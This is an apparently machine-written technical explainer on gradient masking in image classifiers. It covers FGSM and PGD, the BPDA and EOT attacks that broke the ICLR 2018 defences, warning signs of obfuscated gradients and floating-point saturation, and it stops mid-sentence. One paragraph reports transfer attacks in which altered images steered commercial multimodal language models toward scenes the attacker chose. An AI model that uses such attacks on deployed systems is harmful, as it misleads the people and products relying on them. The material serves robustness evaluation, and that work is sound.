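# Gradient masking and shattered gradients: telling truly sparse gradients from hidden ones

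## Adversarial examples, input gradients and what sparsity means

Gradient masking occurs when a neural network has weaknesses that its gradients do not help an attacker find. In an adversarial attack, someone alters an input very slightly to cause an error in the network's output. Many of these attacks use the network's gradient, a list of numbers showing how its error would respond to a small change in each part of the input. If the gradient is useless, the attack fails, even if a better attack would have succeeded. This is a particular problem for networks with sparse gradients, which are mostly zeros. Some researchers regard sparse gradients as a source of robustness, but masked gradients can also be mostly zeros, and counting failed attacks alone does not distinguish the two cases.

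### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a model misclassifies it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines it as an image x′ that is close to the original x but that the model does not assign to the true class. Researchers had demonstrated such inputs against spam filters by 2004. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), two groups independently found an effective way to produce them for neural networks in 2013, by treating the search as an optimisation problem and following gradients.

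The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much an attacker may change an image, and its meaning depends on how the change is measured. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each pixel value may change by at most ε, and all of them may change at once. Under an ℓ2 budget, the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) may not exceed ε, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over the image. Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The usual ℓ∞ budget there is 8/255, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, or about 0.031 when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

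These measures match human eyesight only roughly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a network that kept 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a strong attack. People also misclassified many of the attacked images that the network got wrong. So perhaps no network could score 100% against perturbations this large, and some of the "errors" are images whose class has become doubtful.

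Researchers usually summarise a test by the model's robust accuracy, the share of inputs it still classifies correctly under a given attack. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly without an attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected figures for 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from the public leaderboard RobustBench, all at the 8/255 budget. The robust figures come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The models averaged 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy, and the most robust model reached 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy.

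Robust accuracy is measured under a given attack. An attack that changes the model's answer proves that the image was vulnerable, but when an attack fails, a better one might still have worked. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robustness, and sometimes a very loose one. NIST notes that the field has a history of publishing defences after weak tests, only for stronger attacks to break them.

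### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, and can compute its gradients directly. A black-box attacker lacks this access but may query the model and read its replies, which can be confidence scores or only a final label. They may also use a transfer attack, which means building adversarial examples on a different model that they control and trying them on the target. Transfer attacks don't need the target's gradients, so they are a useful check when those gradients may be misleading.

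Transfer can work well. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered images using only three openly available image-and-text models, then tested them on ten commercial language models that accept images, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. On average, 77.1% of the attacks steered the model towards a scene the attacker chose. Two earlier methods using the same open models had success rates of 36.2% and 44.0%.

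White-box attacks should be stronger than black-box attacks, since a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, where their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against a white-box attack and more than 64% against black-box transfer attacks.

### The input gradient, FGSM and PGD

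A classifier learns by reducing a loss L, a number that is large when the model gives the correct class y a low probability. The input gradient g is the vector of derivatives of L with respect to each input value, with the weights held fixed. (Some papers differentiate a class score instead.) A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so g has 3,072 entries. If one entry is 0.1, raising that pixel value by a tiny amount t raises the loss by about 0.1t. If the entry is negative, the loss falls, and if it is zero, a tiny change to that value has almost no effect on the loss.

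The simplest attack on this basis is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

The sign function returns +1 for a positive entry, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one such step with ε = 0.25 produced an error rate of 99.9% in a simple softmax classifier and 89.4% in a more elaborate network.

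Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(gₜ) )

Here α is the step size and gₜ is the gradient at the current point xₜ, recomputed at each step. The projection Π moves any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. FGSM is the special case of one step with α = ε. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would find examples with significantly higher loss. Their evidence came from networks where following the gradient raises the loss, so it provides little support for the conjecture on networks where it does not.

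Both attacks use only the sign of each gradient entry and ignore its size. An entry of exactly zero has sign zero, so the step doesn't change that pixel value, but an entry of 0.0000001 moves its pixel value by a full step, just as an entry of 0.1 would. If only 30 of the 3,072 entries are non-zero, FGSM changes only 30 pixel values. PGD can change more, because its random start shifts all the values and an entry that is zero at one point may be non-zero at the next. If the zeros persist throughout the region that PGD explores, though, its steps don't change those values either.

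### How much damage a gradient predicts

Three measures of the size of g are in use:

- ‖g‖0, the ℓ0 size, is the number of non-zero entries.
- ‖g‖1, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.
- ‖g‖2, the ℓ2 norm, is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

We can see which of them matters for an attack by treating the loss as linear near x. A change δ then raises the loss by about g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, with one term for each input value, and the attacker wants to make this sum as large as the budget allows.

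Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker may choose each δᵢ separately, anywhere between −ε and ε. The best choice is ε · sign(gᵢ), which contributes ε|gᵢ|. Adding up the contributions gives a rise of ε‖g‖1. This is also the FGSM step, so FGSM would be the best possible attack if the slope really were flat. Under an ℓ2 budget the choices compete for a shared length. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality caps the sum at ‖g‖2 · ‖δ‖2, and the attacker reaches the cap by pointing δ along g, for a rise of ε‖g‖2. In short:

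largest rise in loss ≈ ε‖g‖1 under an ℓ∞ budget, and ≈ ε‖g‖2 under an ℓ2 budget

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) prove this first-order rule for general ℓp budgets in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. The rule does not include the count of nonzero entries, ‖g‖0. That count alone could not determine the predicted damage, because doubling every entry of g doubles the damage and leaves the count unchanged.

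The rule also explains why such small changes do so much harm. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which scores an image by a weighted sum of its pixels, to tell 3s from 7s. For this model, the FGSM step is exactly the most damaging one. It raised the error rate from 1.6% on clean images to 99% at ε = 0.25. The many small changes all pushed the score in the harmful direction, so their effects added up, whereas the effects of random noise of the same size would largely have cancelled out.

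A deep network's loss is not linear in its input, so unless the attack budget is very small, curvature might matter more than the gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with the same architecture by several methods, attacked them with PGD, and found nearly the same relationship between vulnerability and average gradient norm for every method. This supports the rule well, with two reservations. The attack budget was only 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of 8/255. The analysis also assumes a differentiable network, so, as they concede, it arguably may not account for networks with masked gradients.

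### A dense gradient and a sparse one

Two imaginary networks classify the same CIFAR-10 image. For the first network, all 3,072 gradient entries equal 0.001. For the second, 30 entries equal 0.1 and the other 99% are zero. The table adds an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which is also standard for CIFAR-10.

| | Dense gradient | Sparse gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero entries | 3,072 | 30 |
| ℓ1 norm | 3.07 | 3.0 |
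| Predicted rise in loss, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
| ℓ2 norm | 0.055 | 0.55 |
| Predicted rise in loss, ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.27 |

The sparse and dense networks are almost equally vulnerable to the ℓ∞ attacker. With the usual cross-entropy loss (minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class), that probability would fall from 90% to about 82% in either network. The ℓ2 attacker would lower it to about 68% in the sparse network but only to about 88% in the dense one, so sparsity alone does not make a network robust.

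Sparsity can still contribute to ℓ∞ robustness. The ℓ1 norm equals the number of non-zero entries multiplied by their average absolute value, so removing entries helps as long as the remaining ones do not grow to compensate. In the example, they grew a hundredfold. Equivalently, ‖g‖1 can never exceed √‖g‖0 · ‖g‖2. For a gradient of Euclidean length 0.55, thirty non-zero entries allow an ℓ1 norm of at most 3.0, while 3,072 would allow about 30. If training makes the gradient sparser while keeping its Euclidean length steady, ℓ∞ attacks become less effective.

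In practice, sparsity and the ℓ1 norm can change together. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, compared ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with networks trained on adversarial examples. The adversarially trained networks had sparser input gradients with a markedly lower average ℓ1 norm. Someone who measured only sparsity might think it explained the whole improvement in robustness, when under the first-order rule the improvement comes from the lower norm.

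Papers also measure sparsity differently. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in SNNs with Sparse Gradients* (Liu, Bu and colleagues, 2024) uses the number of nonzero entries, ‖g‖0, so a smaller number means a sparser gradient. Lunk and colleagues report the share of entries whose magnitude is below a threshold, so a larger number means a sparser gradient. They also report Hoyer's score, which needs no threshold. Thresholds can mislead. With a cut-off of 0.005, the dense gradient in the table counts as 100% sparse and the sparse one as 99%, even though FGSM would change every pixel value in the dense case.

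### Stable model or blind attack

All of this arithmetic assumes that g accurately describes how the network responds to changes in its input. That assumption fails if the network begins by rounding every pixel value to 0 or 1, with the cut at 0.5. Tiny changes almost never move a value across the cut, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. All three measures of its size are then zero, and the rule predicts no damage. But a value of 0.49 has to rise by only 0.01 to be rounded to 1 instead of 0, which is well inside a budget of 8/255, and enough of these flips could change the network's answer. FGSM would leave that value unchanged, just as it would if the network's output truly did not depend on the pixel. Athalye and colleagues warned in 2018 that defences can look strong merely because their gradients are useless to an attacker.

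The usual explanations of why sparse gradients protect a network tend to fit both networks that are stable and networks whose gradients are masked. Liu and colleagues study spiking neural networks (SNNs), whose units emit 1 when an internal potential crosses a threshold and 0 otherwise. Their intuition is that a sparse gradient keeps an input close to a local minimum, and that in the ideal case gradient-based methods could then produce no adversarial examples. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) similarly argues that sparse input gradients hinder the attacker's optimisation. But when an attack fails on a model with few non-zero gradient entries, the model may be stable, or the attack may have missed adversarial examples because the gradients gave it too little information.

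## What Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found in 2018

Researchers had encountered misleading gradients before 2018. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues used the term gradient masking for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Their example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar image in its training set. The label stays constant until a different training image becomes the most similar, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. The attacker can still build a smoothed version of the classifier, attack that, and try the resulting images on the original.

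The same indirect attack works on other models. The attacker sends queries to the target, trains a substitute network on the replies, runs FGSM on the substitute and transfers the results. Papernot and colleagues tried this on defensive distillation, a training method which they explained as shrinking a network's gradients around its training images. The distilled network resisted direct FGSM but not FGSM through a substitute. They saw a similar pattern in a network trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15. At an attack budget of 0.4, direct FGSM succeeded 43% of the time and FGSM through a substitute 71%. When they trained with a budget of 0.3 instead, the direct attack succeeded 30% of the time and the substitute attack only 10%, as one would expect if the gradients were not masked.

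Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that masking can also arise unintentionally. One-step adversarial training attacks a network with FGSM or a similar method during training and teaches it to classify the results correctly. A network can do well at this either because its loss is low everywhere within the budget or because its loss curves so sharply around each image that a single gradient step goes in a poor direction and produces a weak attack.

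Tramèr and colleagues found this sharp curvature in an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A one-step attack using the network's own gradients caused errors on 26.6% of test images. When they computed the same attack on an undefended network, Inception v4, and used the altered images against the v3 network, it caused errors on 36.3%. The v3 network's own gradients were less useful to the attacker even though they were on average larger than an ordinary network's.

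Inception v3's misleading gradients were a product of training, whereas Athalye and colleagues studied defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. They called the result obfuscated gradients. They examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

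### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Shattered gradients are nonexistent or incorrect. A defence can produce them on purpose, through a non-differentiable operation such as rounding, or by accident, through numerical instability. The definition also includes defences built entirely from differentiable operations if following the gradient "does not maximize classification loss globally", so a differentiable network can still have shattered gradients. Taken literally, this condition is very broad, because gradient ascent rarely guarantees the global maximum on a deep network. The practical test is whether following the gradient gets an attacker reasonably close to that maximum.

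One of the nine defences, for example, was a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, a score computed from an input's distances to its nearest neighbours among clean images. Its inventors did not intend it as a defence, but argued that it was hard to evade. The score is differentiable for a fixed set of neighbours. But as an attacker moves the image, other images become its nearest neighbours, and the gradient does not reflect this change. When the inventors tried to lower the score by gradient descent, they succeeded 0% of the time. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and built adversarial examples that the underlying classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of them as benign, almost the same rate as for unmodified images.

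Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the network or in a transformation of the input. A gradient computed from one random draw may be inaccurate for the next.

Vanishing and exploding gradients often come from defences that run a network many times in a loop before classifying the image. Unrolling the loop gives an extremely deep network. The chain rule multiplies a factor for every layer, so the gradient can shrink almost to zero or become extremely large.

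Only some of these effects would look like sparsity. Rounding produces exact zeros, and a vanishing gradient may have most of its entries below any reasonable threshold. Random gradients and gradients that point the wrong way can be large and dense.

### Recovering a useful gradient

Athalye and colleagues matched each kind with a technique. For shattered gradients they introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. Its simplest form applies to a defence that passes the image x through a preprocessor g and then gives g(x) to an ordinary classifier f. The preprocessor might remove noise or compress the image, so g(x) is close to x, but it has no useful derivative. The attack then runs as follows:

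1. Run the image through the real preprocessor and the real classifier, and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the processed image g(x). The classifier is differentiable, so this works normally.
3. Use that gradient as if it were the gradient with respect to x. This amounts to pretending that g has a derivative of 1.
4. Take a PGD step on x and start again from the new image.

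In symbols, at a point x̂:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂)

In the earlier example of a network that rounds every pixel value to 0 or 1, FGSM could not move a value of 0.49. BPDA can, because it uses the gradient of the classifier behind the rounding. If a brighter pixel would raise that classifier's loss, BPDA increases the value, and once it passes 0.5 the classifier receives a 1 instead of a 0.

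The general form of BPDA handles a layer without useful gradients anywhere in the network. The attacker keeps the real layer in the forward pass, but computes gradients in the backward pass using a smooth function that behaves roughly like it. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function in both passes, the attack was many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another. This makes sense, because the attacker is then optimising against a different network from the one they need to fool. BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because its gradients are only approximate.

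For stochastic gradients they used Expectation over Transformation, or EOT. The attacker aims for an image that fools the network on average over its random choices. If t is a random transformation, the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients:

∇ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ f(t(x)) ]

At each step, the attacker draws several random versions of the defence, computes a gradient for each, averages the gradients, and moves the image in the direction of the average.

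One ICLR defence enlarged each image to a random size and padded it with zeros at a random position, which gives 12,528 combinations. The paper proposing it reported 32.8% accuracy under an attack on a small fixed set of combinations and described an attack over many more as "computationally impossible". Expectation over transformation (EOT) does not need to try every combination, because it averages gradients over fresh random samples at each step. It reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the network got the image wrong ten times out of ten. EOT also broke stochastic activation pruning, which sets the outputs of randomly chosen neurons to zero.

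Reparameterisation deals with vanishing and exploding gradients. Suppose g is a long optimisation loop that cleans up the image. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the loop would leave unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. They can then drop the loop, search over z instead of x, and differentiate f(h(z)) directly.

Athalye and colleagues tried this on Defense-GAN, which uses a generator G that turns a list of numbers z into a picture of a handwritten digit. To classify an image x, the defence searches for the z whose picture is closest to x and classifies that picture. The attack set h = G and minimised

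‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where the first term keeps the picture close to x, the second pushes it towards misclassification, and c sets the balance between them. This worked every time against an idealised Defense-GAN that always finds the closest picture, with changes nearly one and a half times as large as an undefended network needed. It failed against the real Defense-GAN, whose imperfect search moved the adversarial pictures and spoiled the attack. BPDA then succeeded 45% of the time. The theory behind the defence was therefore unsound, but its own inaccuracy gave it some protection.

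### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding is the clearest example of shattering. In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) started from the argument that small input changes are so harmful because networks respond almost linearly. They wanted to break this linearity by replacing each pixel value with a row of bits.

With ten levels, bit k is 1 if the pixel value is greater than k/10 and 0 otherwise. A value of 0.66 exceeds the thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6 but no higher ones, so its code is 1111110000. (An earlier workshop version of *Thermometer Encoding* puts the ones at the other end.) Similar pixel values get similar codes, and the network has a separate set of weights for each bit.

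Each bit is a step function of the pixel value, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist. Standard FGSM and PGD therefore get no useful gradient. A perturbation within the usual budget of 0.031 can still change the code. With ten levels, a pixel at 0.66 can only move between 0.629 and 0.691, without crossing a threshold, but a pixel at 0.68 can cross 0.7 and switch on another bit. The workshop experiments used 16 levels, which puts the thresholds 0.0625 apart, so nearly every pixel value is within 0.031 of a threshold, except those close to 0 or 1.

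To apply BPDA, Athalye and colleagues replaced each step with a ramp on the backward pass:

τ̂ₖ(x) = min( max( x − k/10, 0 ), 1 )

For 0.66, the ten ramp values are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding each one up to a whole number gives 1111110000. (The paper prints the formula with rounding down, but that would turn every bit here into 0.) The ramps have a slope of 1 for the first six bits and 0 for the other four, so the approximate gradient for the pixel is the sum of the loss's derivatives with respect to the first six bits. The attack raises the pixel value if this sum is positive and lowers it if the sum is negative.

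This is a crude guide, because it includes bits such as the first, which no small change to 0.66 could switch off, and leaves out the seventh, which is the next to switch on. BPDA still worked far better than the attack that Buckman and colleagues had designed for their own defence. That attack let the bits take intermediate values during the search and moved them to the nearest valid code at the end. On a CIFAR-10 network with thermometer encoding and no adversarial training, it reduced accuracy to 50% at ε = 0.031. BPDA reduced accuracy to 1% at half that ε and to 0% at the full ε.

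Buckman and colleagues had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, using their own attack to generate the training examples. They reported 79.16% accuracy for this version, and Athalye and colleagues reproduced about 80% with the same attack. BPDA reduced accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept roughly 50%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues explain that the attack used in training was too weak to prepare the network for a stronger one.

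In the original evaluation, Buckman and colleagues' white-box attack, which had full access to the defended network, left accuracy at 80%. Their transfer attack, which used adversarial examples built on an ordinary adversarially trained network, lowered it to 67%, so the white-box attack was clearly missing adversarial examples.

### The nine defences

ICLR 2018 accepted thirteen papers on defences, according to a talk by Athalye and colleagues. They studied the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Before attacking a defence, they reproduced its original results against the weaker attacks its authors had used. They also shared their findings with the authors. The table gives the accuracy that remained after their strongest attacks.

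| Defence | Obfuscated gradients | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 5% |
| Input transformations | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
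| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | 15% |

The ℓ2 budgets here are scaled by the number of pixels, so they are not comparable with the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. Four of the defences (thermometer encoding, input transformations, random resizing and PixelDefend) also had versions with adversarial training, but the table shows them without it. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move an image towards more probable ones before classifying it, did not make an adversarially trained classifier more robust.

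Some of the accuracies originally claimed were far higher. RobustML, a public list of open-source defences, records a claim of 86% accuracy for random resizing at an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255, or about 0.039. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% with a smaller budget. For input transformations such as JPEG compression and rebuilding the image from patches of clean ones, RobustML lists a claim of 70% at a normalised ℓ2 budget of 0.06. Their attack reduced this to 0% at a budget of 0.01, using BPDA for the transformations without derivatives and EOT for the random ones.

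Adversarial training with PGD withstood the new attacks. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 46% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for their method. Athalye and colleagues give two reasons for believing that the method does not obfuscate gradients. Gradient-based attacks sometimes succeed against it, so its gradients contain usable information. The original evaluation also included all the checks for obfuscation that Athalye and colleagues recommend.

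The training method probably helps too. It searches for the most damaging change within the budget and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss there:

minimise over the weights: the average of [ the largest loss within ε of each training image ]

With a one-step search, a network can lower this score by making the search fail, as Inception v3 did. Making a many-step search fail is harder, and Tramèr and colleagues mention a stronger search as one remedy, though it requires a lot of computation. This does not prove that 47% is the true figure, and training on ℓ∞ attacks gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

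Cascade adversarial training also passed, but with much weaker results than training with PGD, which keeps more than 70% accuracy at the same perturbation budget. The cascade method trains one network, generates adversarial examples from it, and then trains a second network on those examples and on one-step attacks. Its developers had already tested it with a strong iterative attack and claimed little robustness, so there was nothing to refute.

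According to the talk, most of the papers whose defences were broken spent about half their length on evaluation, so the failures were not due to carelessness. The evaluations lacked a good adaptive attack, one designed against the finished defence by someone who knows exactly how it works. The PixelDefend paper, for example, dismissed attacks on the whole system because its gradients vanished and the attacks required too much computation. To show that a defence is secure, a defender has to rule out every method of attack.

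A later study, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen more defences with stronger attacks and concluded that the usual way of designing adaptive evaluations was still inadequate.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five behaviours that suggest obfuscated gradients. None of them should occur if the attacks are working properly.

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative attacks. An iterative attack can correct its direction as it goes, so it should find at least as many adversarial examples. If it finds fewer, it has probably become stuck at a local optimum.

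2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks. White-box attacks should be the stronger ones, so if transfer attacks succeed more often, the gradients are leading the white-box attack astray. This is what happened with thermometer encoding.

3. Unbounded attacks do not reach 100% success. With no limit on the change, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so every classifier should fall to 0% accuracy. The authors of Defense-GAN ran an attack with no limit on its ℓ2 size, and it fooled their most vulnerable model only 30% of the time. The sign still turns up in recent work. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked a network for reading ballots with a budget of 255/255, the whole range of pixel values, and one iterative attack left 16% accuracy. The study put this down to gradient masking under the cross-entropy loss.

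4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples when gradient attacks do not. The suggested test is to try 100,000 or more random points within the budget. Random changes mostly cancel out, so a search with useful directions should easily beat one with none.

5. A larger budget does not increase success. Every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a large one, so a good attack can never do worse with more room. Athalye and colleagues expect a much larger budget to produce a much higher success rate. If the curve stays flat, the attack is failing for some reason other than the size of the budget.

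The five tests check whether attacks behave consistently with one another, and none involves measuring a gradient's norm or counting its zeros. Their results therefore depend on which attacks a researcher runs and how well. For instance, a weak transfer attack could fail to beat a white-box attack that is itself failing.

The signs can also disagree. The Inception v3 network that Tramèr and colleagues studied was robust to one-step attacks but vulnerable to iterative ones, which suggests no masking under the first sign. But transfer attacks beat one-step white-box attacks on the same network, which suggests masking. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that the five signs may not perfectly describe every case of masked gradients. Later papers often treated them as a sufficient test anyway. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues,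 2022) argues against this practice.

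## What a gradient's norm can and cannot reveal

Besides the five warning signs, some researchers rely on a simpler check. They compute the input gradient at many test images, confirm that its norm is finite and not zero, and conclude that the network's gradients are not shattered. This requires one backward pass per image and no attack, so it takes much less compute than a proper test.

Researchers sometimes credit this check to the 2018 paper by Athalye and colleagues. For example, *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* uses gradient norms to rule out masking and shattering, and cites the 2018 paper's evaluation guidelines for doing so. But Athalye and colleagues don't recommend measuring norms in their five signs or in their appendices on the local intrinsic dimensionality detector and Defense-GAN. The closest they come is a remark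 that stochastic activation pruning made gradients explode because the computation divided by numbers very close to zero, a problem that measuring the norm would have exposed.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" defines a shattered gradient as "nonexistent or incorrect", and checking the norm mainly detects the first kind. When a gradient does not exist, the computer usually returns zero, infinity or an undefined value, which shows up in the norm. The norm is little help when a gradient exists but is incorrect, because it ignores direction. For example, if the correct gradient is g and the computer returns −g, the norm and the number of zeros are the same, but an attacker who follows −g will lower the loss instead of raising it.

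### Staircases

The function s(x) = ⌊10x⌋/10 rounds x down to the nearest tenth. Like thermometer encoding, it is a step function whose derivative is zero at almost every point. The norm check works here because the gradient's norm is zero at nearly every test image.

A zero gradient norm is a good reason to suspect masking. A classifier gives different scores to a cat and a dog, so its output must change somewhere between the two images. If the gradient is zero wherever anyone measures it, the output probably changes in jumps. But the norm does not show how far away the nearest jump is. If every jump lay outside the perturbation budget, the gradient would still be zero, and the network would be perfectly robust at that image.

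A small change to the function can also remove the warning. Adding a gentle slope to the staircase gives s(x) + 0.01x, whose derivative is 0.01 almost everywhere. This is finite and nonzero, so the function passes the check even though the jumps account for 99% of its rise. A network could behave this way if a small part of the raw image bypassed the rounding step.

### Logits too large for 32-bit arithmetic

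A classifier's raw class scores are called logits. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities by the rule pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), and the cross-entropy loss is −ln p_y, where y is the correct class. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the gradient of this loss:

∇L = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ  (summing over the wrong classes i)

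Following the first term lowers the score of the correct class, and following the others raises the scores of the wrong classes. When the network is very confident, 1 − p_y and every pᵢ are tiny, so the gradient is tiny too. In exact arithmetic, its size would not protect the network from FGSM or PGD, because they use only the sign of each entry.

Computers round the results of arithmetic. In the usual 32-bit format, the next number after 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, or about 1.0000001. Suppose only one wrong class has a non-negligible probability, and let the margin Δ be the correct logit minus that class's logit. Then p_y = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)). Once Δ exceeds 24 ln 2, or about 17, e^(−Δ) is below 2⁻²⁴ and the computer rounds the denominator to exactly 1. The computed p_y is then 1, and the first term of the gradient becomes zero. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial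 Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives precision limits of 2⁻¹⁰ for 16-bit numbers and 2⁻⁵² for 64-bit numbers. By the same reasoning, the thresholds for those formats are margins of about 8 and 37.

The rival's term reaches zero only at a much larger margin. A 32-bit number can be as small as about 10⁻³⁸, so e^(−Δ) does not reach zero until the margin is close to 90 or more, although further multiplications on the way back to the pixels may make the term zero sooner. At margins between 17 and about 90, the gradient may therefore be incomplete without being zero. Take an image with two pixel values and a margin of 20, where ∇z_y = (2, 1) and the rival's gradient is (1, −1). The correct loss gradient is a tiny positive number times (−1, −2), but with the first term missing, the computer returns the same tiny number times (1, −1). FGSM would then raise the first pixel value when it should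 lower it. The norm is about 0.000000003, which is finite and nonzero, so the network passes the check unless the researcher has also set a minimum size.

Yu and Xu point out in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* that at smaller margins the gradient may look normal but still be inaccurate. At a margin of 15, for example, 1 − p_y is about 0.0000003, and rounding can change it by up to a fifth.

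The remedy is to divide all the logits by a constant before computing the loss. Their order stays the same, so the classifier makes the same decisions, but the probabilities are less extreme. Yu and Xu divide by the margin, treated as a fixed number, which brings the margin to 1. They chose 1 by experiment, and Yu and colleagues later derived a value intended to minimise the error.

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues found to resist direct FGSM, is the classic case of gradient masking. The defender trains a network with its logits divided by a temperature T, then trains a second network of the same size on the first one's output probabilities, again dividing by T. The second network learns to compensate for the division by producing logits about T times larger than normal. The defender then omits the division when the network classifies new images, so nothing offsets the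 larger logits. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that the average ℓ1 norm of the logits was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one with T = 100.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), a longer paper by Carlini and Wagner, reports that the gradient was so small that it became zero as a 32-bit number, so an older attack based on a general-purpose optimiser stopped without making progress. Dividing the logits by T restored the gradient. In their shorter paper, Carlini and Wagner made this change and two smaller ones to an attack that distillation had limited to a success rate of 0.45%. The modified attack made the network classify 96.4% of MNIST images as a digit of the attacker's choice, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

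A gradient norm of zero would have been a correct sign of a problem with defensive distillation. Dividing the logits by the temperature T restored the gradients, but FGSM still failed, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* doesn't explain why. The paper's own attacks succeeded every time on the same type of network, so someone who saw a nonzero norm after the division and then relied on FGSM would have wrongly concluded that the network was robust.

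Saturation also affects measurements of sparsity. Croce and Hein studied a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues that is 81.30% accurate on clean images. Almost every entry of its input gradient was zero, and PGD on the cross-entropy loss was ineffective. When they divided the logits by constants up to 1,000, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness. In their main tests, an improved version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, without rescaling, left 79.67% accuracy, while AutoAttack, introduced in the same paper, left 40.22%. Rescaling did not change the network's decision on any image, so the zeros came from the loss and the number format. Anyone who reports gradient sparsity from the cross-entropy loss should at least check that it remains when the logits are rescaled.

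Croce and Hein also proposed a loss that does not depend on this scale, the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

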